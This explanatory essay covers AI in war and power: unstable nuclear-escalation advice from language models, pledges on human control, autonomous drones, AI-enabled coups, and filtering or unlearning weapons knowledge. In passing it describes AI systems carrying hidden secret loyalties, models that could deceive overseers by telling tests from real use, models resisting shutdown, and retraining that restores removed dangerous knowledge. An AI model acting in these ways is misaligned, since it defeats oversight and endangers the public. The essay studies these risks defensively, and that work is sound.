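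These experiments can't estimate the chance of a real war, but they can show whether a model's advice is stable enough to rely on, and so far it isn't. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Changing the country from the United States to North Korea raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes from 10% to 31%, though some of the increase may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same final move of a fictional conflict in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

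An adviser who asks a model the question only once gets one answer with a fluent justification, and no sign that the model might give the opposite answer if asked again. These experiments don't show whether a president would follow such advice, because the models either made the decisions themselves or answered questions with no leader involved. To learn how the advice affects human authority, researchers would have to randomly assign experienced officials to receive it or not, and compare the two groups' choices.

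### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the one area in which the United States and China have explicitly endorsed human authority. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). This was a change for China, which two months earlier had declined to sign a non-binding declaration on the same principle at a summit in Seoul, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

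The promise was also easy to make: Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it did not stem from any fear that either country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Jensen and colleagues count similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea. But no government has formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

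The principle has survived the change of president, but in broader and looser wording. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) urged the two leaders in May to reaffirm the Lima statement. After they met at the White House in September 2026, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control", without mentioning nuclear weapons in that line. The United States, in its own account, announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

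Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work.

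Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons but sets a weaker requirement, because someone can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it, like the officer who approves a list in seconds. The word "major" leaves an even bigger gap. The boat that fired at a flare was not conducting a major operation, and a promise limited to major operations does little to prevent the small attacks that cause large ones.

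The Lima wording has a different limit, since it covers only the final decision. A president who gets a false warning from one program and a list of options from another still decides whether to launch. The promise is also harder to verify than earlier arms control agreements, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. It is still worth having because it gives officials in both countries a reason to reject designs that would break it.

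### Weapons that need no operators

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that with most weapons, killing more people takes more people. A thousand rifles need a thousand soldiers, whom someone has to recruit, feed and persuade. Weapons that find their own victims don't each need a soldier, so anyone who can buy ten thousand can launch them all. Russell therefore classes small autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave buildings standing, could select victims by age, sex or apparent ethnicity, and could be used in any quantity.

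In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell described a lethal quadcopter as small as a tin of shoe polish, carrying about three grams of explosive, and said that a shipping container could hold a million of them. That is a high estimate, because a large container carries about 27 tonnes and has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, which allows each drone 27 grams and 67 cubic centimetres, including its battery and explosive. The Black Hornet, a military reconnaissance helicopter of about that weight, flies for about 25 minutes and carries no explosive. Drones weighing a kilogram would be far more practical, and a container could carry perhaps ten or twenty thousand of them.

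A Ukrainian operation in June 2025 showed that such an attack is possible. Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, a requirement that currently limits the size of such attacks. If the drones had found the bombers without pilots, Ukraine would have needed only the drivers and planners, and could have sent a thousand drones with hardly any more people.

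Scharre objected to this kind of scenario in 2017, after Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students and politicians. Scharre argued that the film's future could come true only if governments mass-produced such weapons, failed to keep them from terrorists and found no defence, and if the terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.

The war in Ukraine has since weakened the first objection. Ukraine alone built more than two million drones in 2024, and simple attack models cost around $500. Ten thousand would cost $5 million, which any government and many criminal organisations could afford, though reliable software for finding people would add to the cost.

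A better objection is that defences can stop drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Nets and walls stop many drones. But if 80% of ten thousand drones failed, two thousand would still get through. Jamming would also work less well against drones that need no radio link, and no country can put nets over all its cities.

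Logistics also limit the scale of an attack. Someone has to charge the batteries, transport the drones to within a few kilometres of the victims and launch them before anyone notices. After the first wave, people would stay indoors. This makes an attack that kills thousands much more plausible than one that kills millions, at least with small drones. A group of 19 hijackers killed thousands on 11 September 2001, but unlike that attack, one with autonomous drones would not need men who were willing to die.

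A duty to approve each target would do little to prevent mass killing. Ten willing killers taking 20 seconds per target, the pace one source alleged for Lavender, could approve ten thousand victims in under six hours. Murderers would also ignore the duty. Russell's argument therefore supports limits on making and selling the weapons, much as the treaty against chemical weapons restricts stockpiles and ingredients as well as the weapons' use.

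### Armies that need consent

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally has always needed other people to do much of the work. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or stall. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for these people. If AI systems can do their jobs, a head of state could replace them with machines that obey one person.

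Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that appear to serve the state, and activate it later. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A coup would not require a fully automated military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

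Replacing soldiers with machines would remove a check on leaders, because machines would have no reason to hold back as troops did in South Korea. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. The troops moved slowly, some of them visibly reluctant, and 190 lawmakers got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

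Other soldiers have obeyed much worse orders. In July 1942, a German police battalion was ordered to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. Its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. In *Ordinary Men*, the historian Christopher Browning writes that about a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted. More dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot continued until the end.

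Sometimes an officer's refusal doesn't prevent a killing, because the government finds someone else to give the order. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him and found other officers to lead the troops, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Soldiers can also still kill when they see their victims. In 2025, a UN commission found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine's Kherson province amounted to crimes against humanity. The drone pilots had watched their victims on live video.

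These cases suggest that soldiers are more likely to refuse orders when they see the victims as their own people and think the ruler may lose. Their refusal is therefore a useful check against coups but a weak one against the massacre of foreigners or a despised minority. Human armies can also be a threat themselves, since soldiers carry out most coups. A machine force that obeyed the constitution would be safer than a disloyal army, but citizens would have to trust whoever wrote and updated its software.

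### Why a few commanders are not enough

The check that soldiers provide by refusing criminal orders depends on how many people can refuse, so keeping a few human commanders in charge of the machines may not preserve it. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing a criminal order, independently of the others. At least one of 500 soldiers is then practically certain to refuse, but there is a 77% chance (0.95<sup>5</sup>) that none of five commanders will.

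Even that calculation overstates how much of a check the commanders would be, because a ruler can personally choose five loyal ones and replace any who hesitate. Soldiers influence one another, as Józefów shows, and a few refusals don't stop a massacre if enough people carry on, so the public's protection comes from the ruler's need for a large number of people who are hard to replace.

A machine force commanded by a few people could satisfy most definitions of meaningful human control, because each commander could understand the weapons, approve every target and accept responsibility. The argument based on soldiers' ability to refuse is that violence should also need the cooperation of many people, which those definitions don't require. To ensure this, a law would have to require a minimum number of people for a given amount of force, or limit the size of a machine force that a few people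 can command.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose building the refusal into the machines instead. They say AI systems, including military ones, should follow the law and decline to help with coups, and independent experts should check them for secret loyalties. Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The company observes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of them. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures even if Anthropic asks.

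A model's refusal might work better than human conscience in some ways, because nobody can threaten a model's family or promise it a promotion. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, not the software in other companies' weapons. A government that controls a model's weights can also retrain it until it obeys. And copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, where soldiers might judge differently, so a deception that works on one copy may work on all of them.

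A machine that is supposed to refuse unlawful violence must be able to recognise it. That requires knowledge of what a massacre looks like, how coups begin and what rulers say to justify them. Information isolation would withhold this knowledge.

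## What it would mean to isolate a machine from violence

A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd knows what the bullets would do. Under information isolation, a machine would lack the knowledge to refuse for that reason, but the hope is that it would be more dependable because it would also know too little to help with a killing, no matter who gave the order. This trade is hard to judge in general because a developer could withhold several kinds of knowledge about violence, and a machine can have any one of them without the others.

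### Four things to withhold

General knowledge of violence is roughly what any adult knows, including that bullets kill, that countries fight wars, and what counts as a threat or a massacre. Technical weapons knowledge is what someone would need to make or use a particular weapon, such as the steps for producing a nerve agent or a method of breaking into a power company's computers. Live data about people and targets includes where somebody is now, what they look like, or how much heat a tank gives off. A machine can also have a task that contributes to violence, or a connection to a weapon.

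Information isolation would withhold the knowledge and the data, and non-involvement would withhold the task and the connection. Each machine in the table has only one of these four.

| What it has | Example | What it could contribute to a killing |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A history tutor trained on school textbooks and novels | Almost nothing that its user doesn't already know |
| Technical weapons knowledge | A program on an engineer's computer that calculates where a shell will land | Skill that an amateur gunner lacks |
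| Live data | A phone company's record of where every handset is | The victim's whereabouts |
| A connection to a weapon | A kitchen timer wired to a bomb | The explosion |

The timer and the phone record contain nothing about violence, yet either could contribute more to a murder than the history tutor could. How much a machine understands about violence is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is, which is a difficulty for a proposal that focuses on understanding.

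An armed weapon can also have plenty of live data about objects but none about people, as an antimissile gun does. Russell (2022) excludes antimissile systems from his worries about lethal autonomous weapons because they target missiles, not humans.

### Who would withhold what

Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, worked with Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and the British government's AI Security Institute to study whether developers could prevent a model from helping to build a biological weapon by keeping the technical knowledge out of its training. According to Fortune (2025), nobody had publicly explored the idea before.

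Shay Ben-Moshe's online post *On excluding dangerous information from training* argues more broadly for leaving out the knowledge that makes cyberattacks and biological weapons possible. Its detailed list for cybersecurity, the field Ben-Moshe knows better, includes records of specific software flaws, techniques for exploiting them, the defences an attacker has to get around, and the usual hacking tools. A small AI model could find this material, and missing some of it would be acceptable because models need many examples to learn anything well.

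Ben-Moshe acknowledges that the idea would not solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and would do little about a superintelligent machine. Security testers, scientists and militaries might still want the excluded knowledge and could train their own narrow models. So the proposal might stop a chatbot from helping an amateur attacker, but militaries could still build machines for war.

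A parallel proposal is to leave papers on machine learning and discussions of alignment out of a model's training data. A model with bad aims could deceive its overseers only if it knew a good deal about its situation, including that it was in training, what the testers were looking for, and how to tell a test from real use. Leaving the material out could make this harder to learn. Developers who want models to help with alignment research could train a model without the material, test it, and add the material later if the model seemed safe. The proposal would not withhold material on violence, such as writing about artillery, but the same order might work there too.

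*AI Safety Proposal*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, comes closest to withholding general concepts from a machine. It calls for a powerful base model that is "blind to philosophical, ethical, and existential concepts". Humans and specialised AIs would screen the model's training data for ideas such as death and the value of life, and a human board would approve updates. The aim is to keep the model from valuing its own existence and resisting shutdown, and the post does not mention violence.

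A model with no concept of death would understand much less about violence, but it would also lack the main reason not to kill anyone. Few people would want to work near a robot like the one in a science fiction story by Isaac Asimov, which Clarke (1993) recalls in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*. When a human appeals to mercy and forgiveness, the robot replies, "I am not acquainted with those words."

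Critics who do mention violence write about pictures. A writer for Tech Policy Press was troubled to find images of historical atrocities filed under unrelated categories in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that developers used to train image generators. The complaint seems to be that a model would learn what a Nazi soldier looks like without learning what the Nazis did, and the way to fix that is to teach the model more.

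One precedent for excluding a whole category of material is a September 2024 pledge by Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI to remove nude images from their training data "when appropriate", according to ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery by curbing nudity*. But violence is much harder to define than nudity. A list of weapons keywords in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes "nuclear fission" and "radioactive material" alongside "nerve agent" and "homemade nuke". A filter that dropped every page containing one of those phrases would remove a lot of ordinary physics, and it would miss violence described in other terms, such as a stabbing in a novel.

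Other authors would keep machines away from weapons without restricting what the machines know. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, thinks the best way to prevent AI from starting a nuclear war is to deny computers the ability to launch one. It would also keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control, and most command and intelligence work for the near future.

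Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, discussed an experiment in which game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind sometimes shot each other with virtual lasers while competing for apples. Loukides argued that the programs fired because the game let them, so people who don't want AI to shoot shouldn't give it guns. This rule would still allow a model to read any book on nuclear strategy.

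In a forum post, Lucas Pfeifer asks the whole world to stop building intelligent machines designed to kill people. Replying to critics, Pfeifer suggests limiting how intelligent such machines may be. Information isolation takes nearly the opposite approach, withholding knowledge from intelligent machines rather than limiting the intelligence of armed ones.

None of these authors asks for a machine that has never heard of war.

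### The argument for ignorance

The case for the full proposal has to be put together from these partial ones. It would run roughly as follows:

1. A machine cannot use knowledge that it does not have.
2. Ignorance still protects people when a user has bad intentions or the machine has bad values.
3. Most useful work needs no knowledge of violence.
4. So developers should withhold that knowledge from machines meant for useful work.

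Isolation is attractive mainly because a clever prompt can get around a model's refusal but can't extract knowledge the model never had. If a model never learned how to make a nerve agent, its developers don't need to be sure of its values to know it won't explain how. Ben-Moshe adds that an attacker would have to train an advanced model from scratch, or obtain an existing model's weights and teach it the missing material. Both take skill, money and time.

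### Looking it up and working it out

Ben-Moshe recognised that a model could find the excluded material on the internet or work it out independently, but expected both abilities to arrive later than other dangers from AI. Models now search the web routinely, so withholding a published fact achieves little unless someone also restricts what they can read.

Whether a model can work out what it was never taught depends on how much is missing. Suppose a task needs ten facts that the developers left out, and the model can deduce each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then *r*<sup>10</sup>, which is about 0.1% if *r* is 0.5 and about 35% if *r* is 0.9.

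The model is crude because it ignores that a machine can try again after a failure and that some steps need a laboratory as well as an idea. But it suggests that isolation works well against weak reasoners and much less well against strong ones, which people have most reason to fear. Ben-Moshe presents exclusion as a way to gain time for safety research, which seems right.

General knowledge of violence is even harder to keep out of a model because it takes so little deduction. A model that has learned medicine and mechanics knows that people die if they lose enough blood and that a sharp edge cuts when pressed. From these facts it can infer in one step that stabbing someone can kill them, and developers could prevent that inference only by removing much of medicine or mechanics from what the model learns.

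### Robots that don't know what they are doing

Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) is a good counterexample to the claim that a machine's ignorance protects people from users with bad intentions. Its robots obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The detective Elijah Baley investigates a murder on Solaria, a planet where robots do all the work. Someone has beaten a man to death, and nobody can find the weapon.

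The weapon was a robot's arm. A roboticist named Jothan Leebig had instructed a household robot to detach its arm and hand it to the victim's wife during a heated argument, and she hit her husband with it. Leebig also tricked other robots into poisoning a security chief's drink.

Those robots would have refused to take part if they had understood the plan. Baley concludes that the First Law only forbids a robot from doing what will, "to its knowledge", harm a human being. A clever criminal could therefore divide a murder among several robots so that none of them recognised it.

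A novel is not evidence about real machines, and Asimov's robots were only partly isolated from violence. They knew what injury was, but they did not know Leebig's plan. The robot that witnessed the murder broke down because it had allowed a human to come to harm. Robots with no general knowledge of injury would have been even easier for Leebig to use, because he would not have needed to hide anything from them.

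A modern version needs only a language model. Someone asks it to work out from phone records where each of twelve people sleeps, then to plan the quickest route past all twelve addresses, and then to write a message that would persuade each person to open the door at night. A model that knew about death squads might well object by the third request, but a model isolated from knowledge of violence would treat all three as routine office work.

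The knowledgeable model could also be fooled, for instance if the requests came from three separate accounts. Knowledge makes it possible for a machine to refuse but does not guarantee that it will. Clarke observes that a robot may need to recognise illegal orders and decline or at least question them, which an isolated machine cannot do.

Withholding dangerous information from a machine can stop it from supplying that information, but people can still use the machine as a tool. Withholding technical weapons knowledge is often worthwhile, because a model can recognise a request for a nerve agent without having the information needed to make one. It is usually a mistake to withhold general knowledge, because the model would use that knowledge to recognise the request.

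Asimov distrusted what he called a "retreat from knowledge". He wrote in a 1984 guide to science that knowledge can create problems, but "it is not through ignorance that we can solve them" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Ignorance*). He was writing about human ignorance, though, and leaving a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot doesn't make any scientist more ignorant.

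One possible fix is to keep the main model ignorant of violence and put a filter that knows about it in front. If the filter could only allow or block requests, nobody could get instructions for violence out of it, but it would still have to be taught everything about violence that the main model lacks. Fortune (2017) reported on companies whose software detects violent video, and found that its performance depends on the quality of its training examples. Engineers who could not find a suitable scene filmed one in the office, and one executive said that the training had to continue as people found new ways to be gruesome.

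### Useful work that involves violence

Many useful jobs, such as screening for violence, require some knowledge of violence. Ben-Moshe argues that most legitimate uses of AI don't involve attack techniques, and that the excluded material is narrow enough for a model to do without. One reader objected that a model ignorant of cybersecurity would write insecure code. Even if the model warned its users, the reader argued, people in a hurry would ignore the warning, and criminals could take over their computers.

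Ben-Moshe replied that writing safe code and attacking it take different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, but not how attackers exploit each one. Compilers and operating systems also supply many of the defences automatically. Developers should probably keep the material on avoiding mistakes.

The reply is convincing for software, and a similar one probably works for chemical weapons. A doctor treating a poisoned patient needs to know what a nerve agent does to the body and which drugs counteract it, but not how to manufacture it. The argument is weaker for bomb disposal, because the person making a device safe has to understand how it was built.

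Isolating a machine from general knowledge of violence doesn't work at all. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a program that screens requests to AI models, gives examples of harmless subjects, including reporting on war and terrorism, writing thrillers and historical battle scenes, teaching self-defence, discussing the history of chemical weapons, and supporting survivors. A lawyer's work on an asylum claim or a nurse's question about a gunshot wound would belong on the same list. All of these tasks require a model with knowledge of violence.

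The companies and researchers who test AI models already distinguish general from technical knowledge. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, allows a model to describe the creation or use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but not to enable, encourage or endorse making them. The boundary is blurry, since a sufficiently detailed description is a set of instructions, and the standard applies to what a model answers rather than what it learns. But removing all knowledge of a subject that a model is allowed to describe would make little sense.

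### Why isolation doesn't work for armed machines

A weapon that selects its own targets needs data about them. To select them lawfully, it would also have to recognise surrender and serious wounds, and distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle. Isolation would remove this knowledge along with the rest of the machine's general knowledge of violence.

A weapon isolated from violence either doesn't work or works unlawfully. Loukides similarly argues that people who want an AI that may shoot a wolf but not a human have to teach it what humans are and how to behave around them. He would still prefer not to give it a gun.

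Teaching the machine more may not be enough either. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) argues that a decision to use force takes "prudential judgment", which depends on more than numerical analysis of data about lawful and unlawful attacks. The Lieber Institute's review *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025) says that bias makes it very hard to build systems that consistently reflect human norms. If both are right, an armed machine that knew the law might still apply it badly, though a machine that didn't know the law would have no chance of applying it well.

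Technical knowledge is the only kind an armed drone could easily do without. It needs to recognise a tank, but it doesn't need information on how to make the explosive in its warhead or culture anthrax.

The antimissile gun works without any data about people, but it is safe only when its crew, using knowledge the gun lacks, switches it on at a time and place where a fast object on a collision course is almost certainly a missile. In *The Naked Sun*, Leebig plans to build spaceships with robot brains and no crew. Such a ship would assume that other ships carried no people either, so it could destroy them all without knowingly breaking the First Law.

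Selective ignorance can be even more dangerous. Clarke points out that a robot's builder could define "human" by skin colour, height or accent, and the robot would then protect only people who fit that definition. A government that wanted a machine to massacre a minority could keep the machine's rule against killing but exclude the victims from the definition of a person.

Isolation can apply only to unarmed systems, and they have to stay unarmed. Several commenters on Pfeifer's post doubted that this was possible for a very capable AI, because they thought it could acquire weapons on its own. One argued that keeping weapons from AI would never decide whether humanity survived, but conceded that it could prevent serious harm on a smaller scale. That is a large concession, since people have good reason to prevent disasters short of extinction.

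*If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour of banning remote-controlled weapons*, a newsletter essay, argues that an AI good at hacking could take over a remotely piloted drone just as well as an autonomous one, so only people at the site should be able to drop bombs or fire weapons. This is the most thorough way to cut AI off from weapons, and the least likely to happen, because armies would have to give up drones they now rely on.

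Even if a machine had no link to any weapon, the people at the weapons site would still take orders from elsewhere, and someone could use generative AI to fake an order to attack. An officer who believed the faked voice on the phone could then carry it out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants safeguards to prevent this.

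## Can knowledge of violence be removed from a model?

Developers can keep a language model from learning much of a technical subject by deleting text about it before training. Researchers have done this with medicine and the biology behind bioweapons, and the resulting models were about as good as ordinary ones at most other things. The method is much less promising for violence in general, because it is hard to say which texts are about violence, and deleting them all would remove a great deal of history, law, medicine and fiction.

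### Data filtering, step by step

To filter training data, developers define the category of text they want to exclude, train a classifier to recognise it, remove the text it flags, and train a model on the rest. They then test whether the model lacks the unwanted knowledge and whether it has kept its other abilities.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the process. In this study, EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute tried to make models ignorant of bioweapons. The team defined dangerous biology using WMDP-Bio, an existing set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and bioterrorism. The questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without containing it. The set comes with 24,453 research papers on those subjects and 66,360 on ordinary biology. In effect, the team set out to exclude anything that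 resembled the first group of papers.

In the classifier's first stage, a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the second, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same study, says that the pipeline screened more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

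O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, varying only the filtering. The strong filter discarded every document the blocklist flagged, removing 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a short final stage with more specialised text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed only 4.96%.

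| Model | Bioweapons-related biology, multiple choice | The same subject, each answer judged separately | MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25% on either biology test. Filtering removed nearly all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, but at most half of it in the multiple-choice format. EleutherAI describes the result as near random chance, which fits the second column of scores much better than the first.

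Some of the remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks rather than knowledge, and the scores don't measure how much. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so the team had already dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone.

Filtering did little harm to other abilities. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. Still, the result suggests that a developer can discard a good deal of text without making the model much worse.

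### Retraining and supplied text

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so removing knowledge is only useful if the model doesn't easily relearn it. After 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal response to a chosen subject. In this study its effect soon wore off, even when the retraining text was unrelated to biology.

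O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, because somebody who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They hope the difficulty of finding good text will be a greater obstacle. WMDP reports spending over $200,000 on its questions and papers, and someone assembling truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise. EleutherAI therefore claims only "tamper-resistance", which could stop people who have little data, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining.

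Filtering was far less effective when the model was given text containing the answer. The team wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a paper summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking was much more effective because it disrupts a model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood both retraining and text that supplied the answer.

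A company that runs its own model could make some use of this weakness. EleutherAI suggests leaving sensitive knowledge out of the general model and connecting the model to a database of that material only for trusted users. This works as long as the company controls what the model can access, but the company loses that control once the weights are public.

### Defining harm in words

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering the training data cut the model's score on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The team calls this a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%, and filtering removed a third of the model's advantage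 over that. This is a fair measure, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing, so it had little weapons knowledge to remove.

In the experiment, the team compared six classifiers for dangerous text, using test documents written by an AI model. A large model given a written description of the forbidden content performed best. But when the team added it to the filter for real training text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly *higher* on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. A smaller classifier trained on labelled examples worked better.

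Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. They had this trouble with weapons of mass destruction, a subject whose central cases are fairly clear. A written description of violence would have to cover far more borderline cases.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text, because a long article may contain a single unwanted sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine.

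The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

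The models still answered questions about medicine, but often incoherently, and one response called bone cysts a type of bacteria. A model with a subject removed in this way may therefore produce confident nonsense about it unless the developer also trains the model to decline such questions.

The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and even a few more random errors made filtering substantially less effective. Rathi and Radford could compensate by flagging more text, but then the model also got worse at everything else. Text about medicine is easier to label than text about violence because medicine has a specialised vocabulary.

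### Putting the knowledge where developers can delete it

Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part that developers can switch off. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of the weights in each layer and let text labeled as biology change only those weights. They trained on some of the other text with the reserved weights switched off, and on the rest with the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

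The method's main advantage is that it tolerates mislabelled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights too. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model and deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

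That would be valuable for a subject as hard to label as violence. But the Wikipedia model had only 254 million weights, the method needed 5% to 6% more computation, and Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. The method also needs a definition of violence. If battles are labeled as violence half the time and as history the other half, the model has no consistent place to store knowledge of them.

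*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a related idea to mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many small networks, or "experts". Its method moves hazardous knowledge into separate experts that a developer can remove. A company could then run the full model for vetted customers and a reduced one for everyone else, as Shilov and colleagues also propose.

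### The limits of unlearning

Unlearning alters a finished model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. It takes much less computing power than training again from scratch, and for a model that already exists it may be the only practical choice. But it tends to suppress knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

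The table gives the amount of retraining text after which a model recovered to the level of one that had learned from unfiltered text.

| Study | Subject and model size | After unlearning | After document filtering | Strongest method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, 254 million weights | 13 million tokens | 85 to 92 million | 92 million, with removable weights |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, about 1 billion weights | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million, with suppression during training |
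| O'Brien and colleagues | Bioweapons-related biology, 6.9 billion weights | Recovered early (circuit breaking) | Not fully recovered after about 300 million | Filtering, alone or with circuit breaking |

The middle row comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). They filtered medical documents out of the training text, then used some of them as negative examples, regularly adjusting the weights during training to make medical text *less* probable. This made the model about twenty times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did. Applying a standard unlearning method to the filtered model after training added very little.

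Every method Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed. Assuming roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the filtered model caught up after training on less text than a single novel, and the suppressed model after about sixteen novels' worth.

Glarou and Jaggi's result for filtering looks alarming beside the 300 million tokens of retraining that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The studies used different subjects, models and retraining, but the difference in how they measured knowledge probably matters most. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of a medical paper long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam. Neither result reliably predicts how long a much larger model would stay ignorant.

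### Why violence is harder than biology

The biology filter succeeded partly because its subject is concentrated in a small share of documents. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two terms from the blocklist, so a simple word search could approve them. Violence has no specialised vocabulary, so a word list for it would have the same problem as the list of weapons keywords, which would flag ordinary physics but miss a stabbing in a novel.

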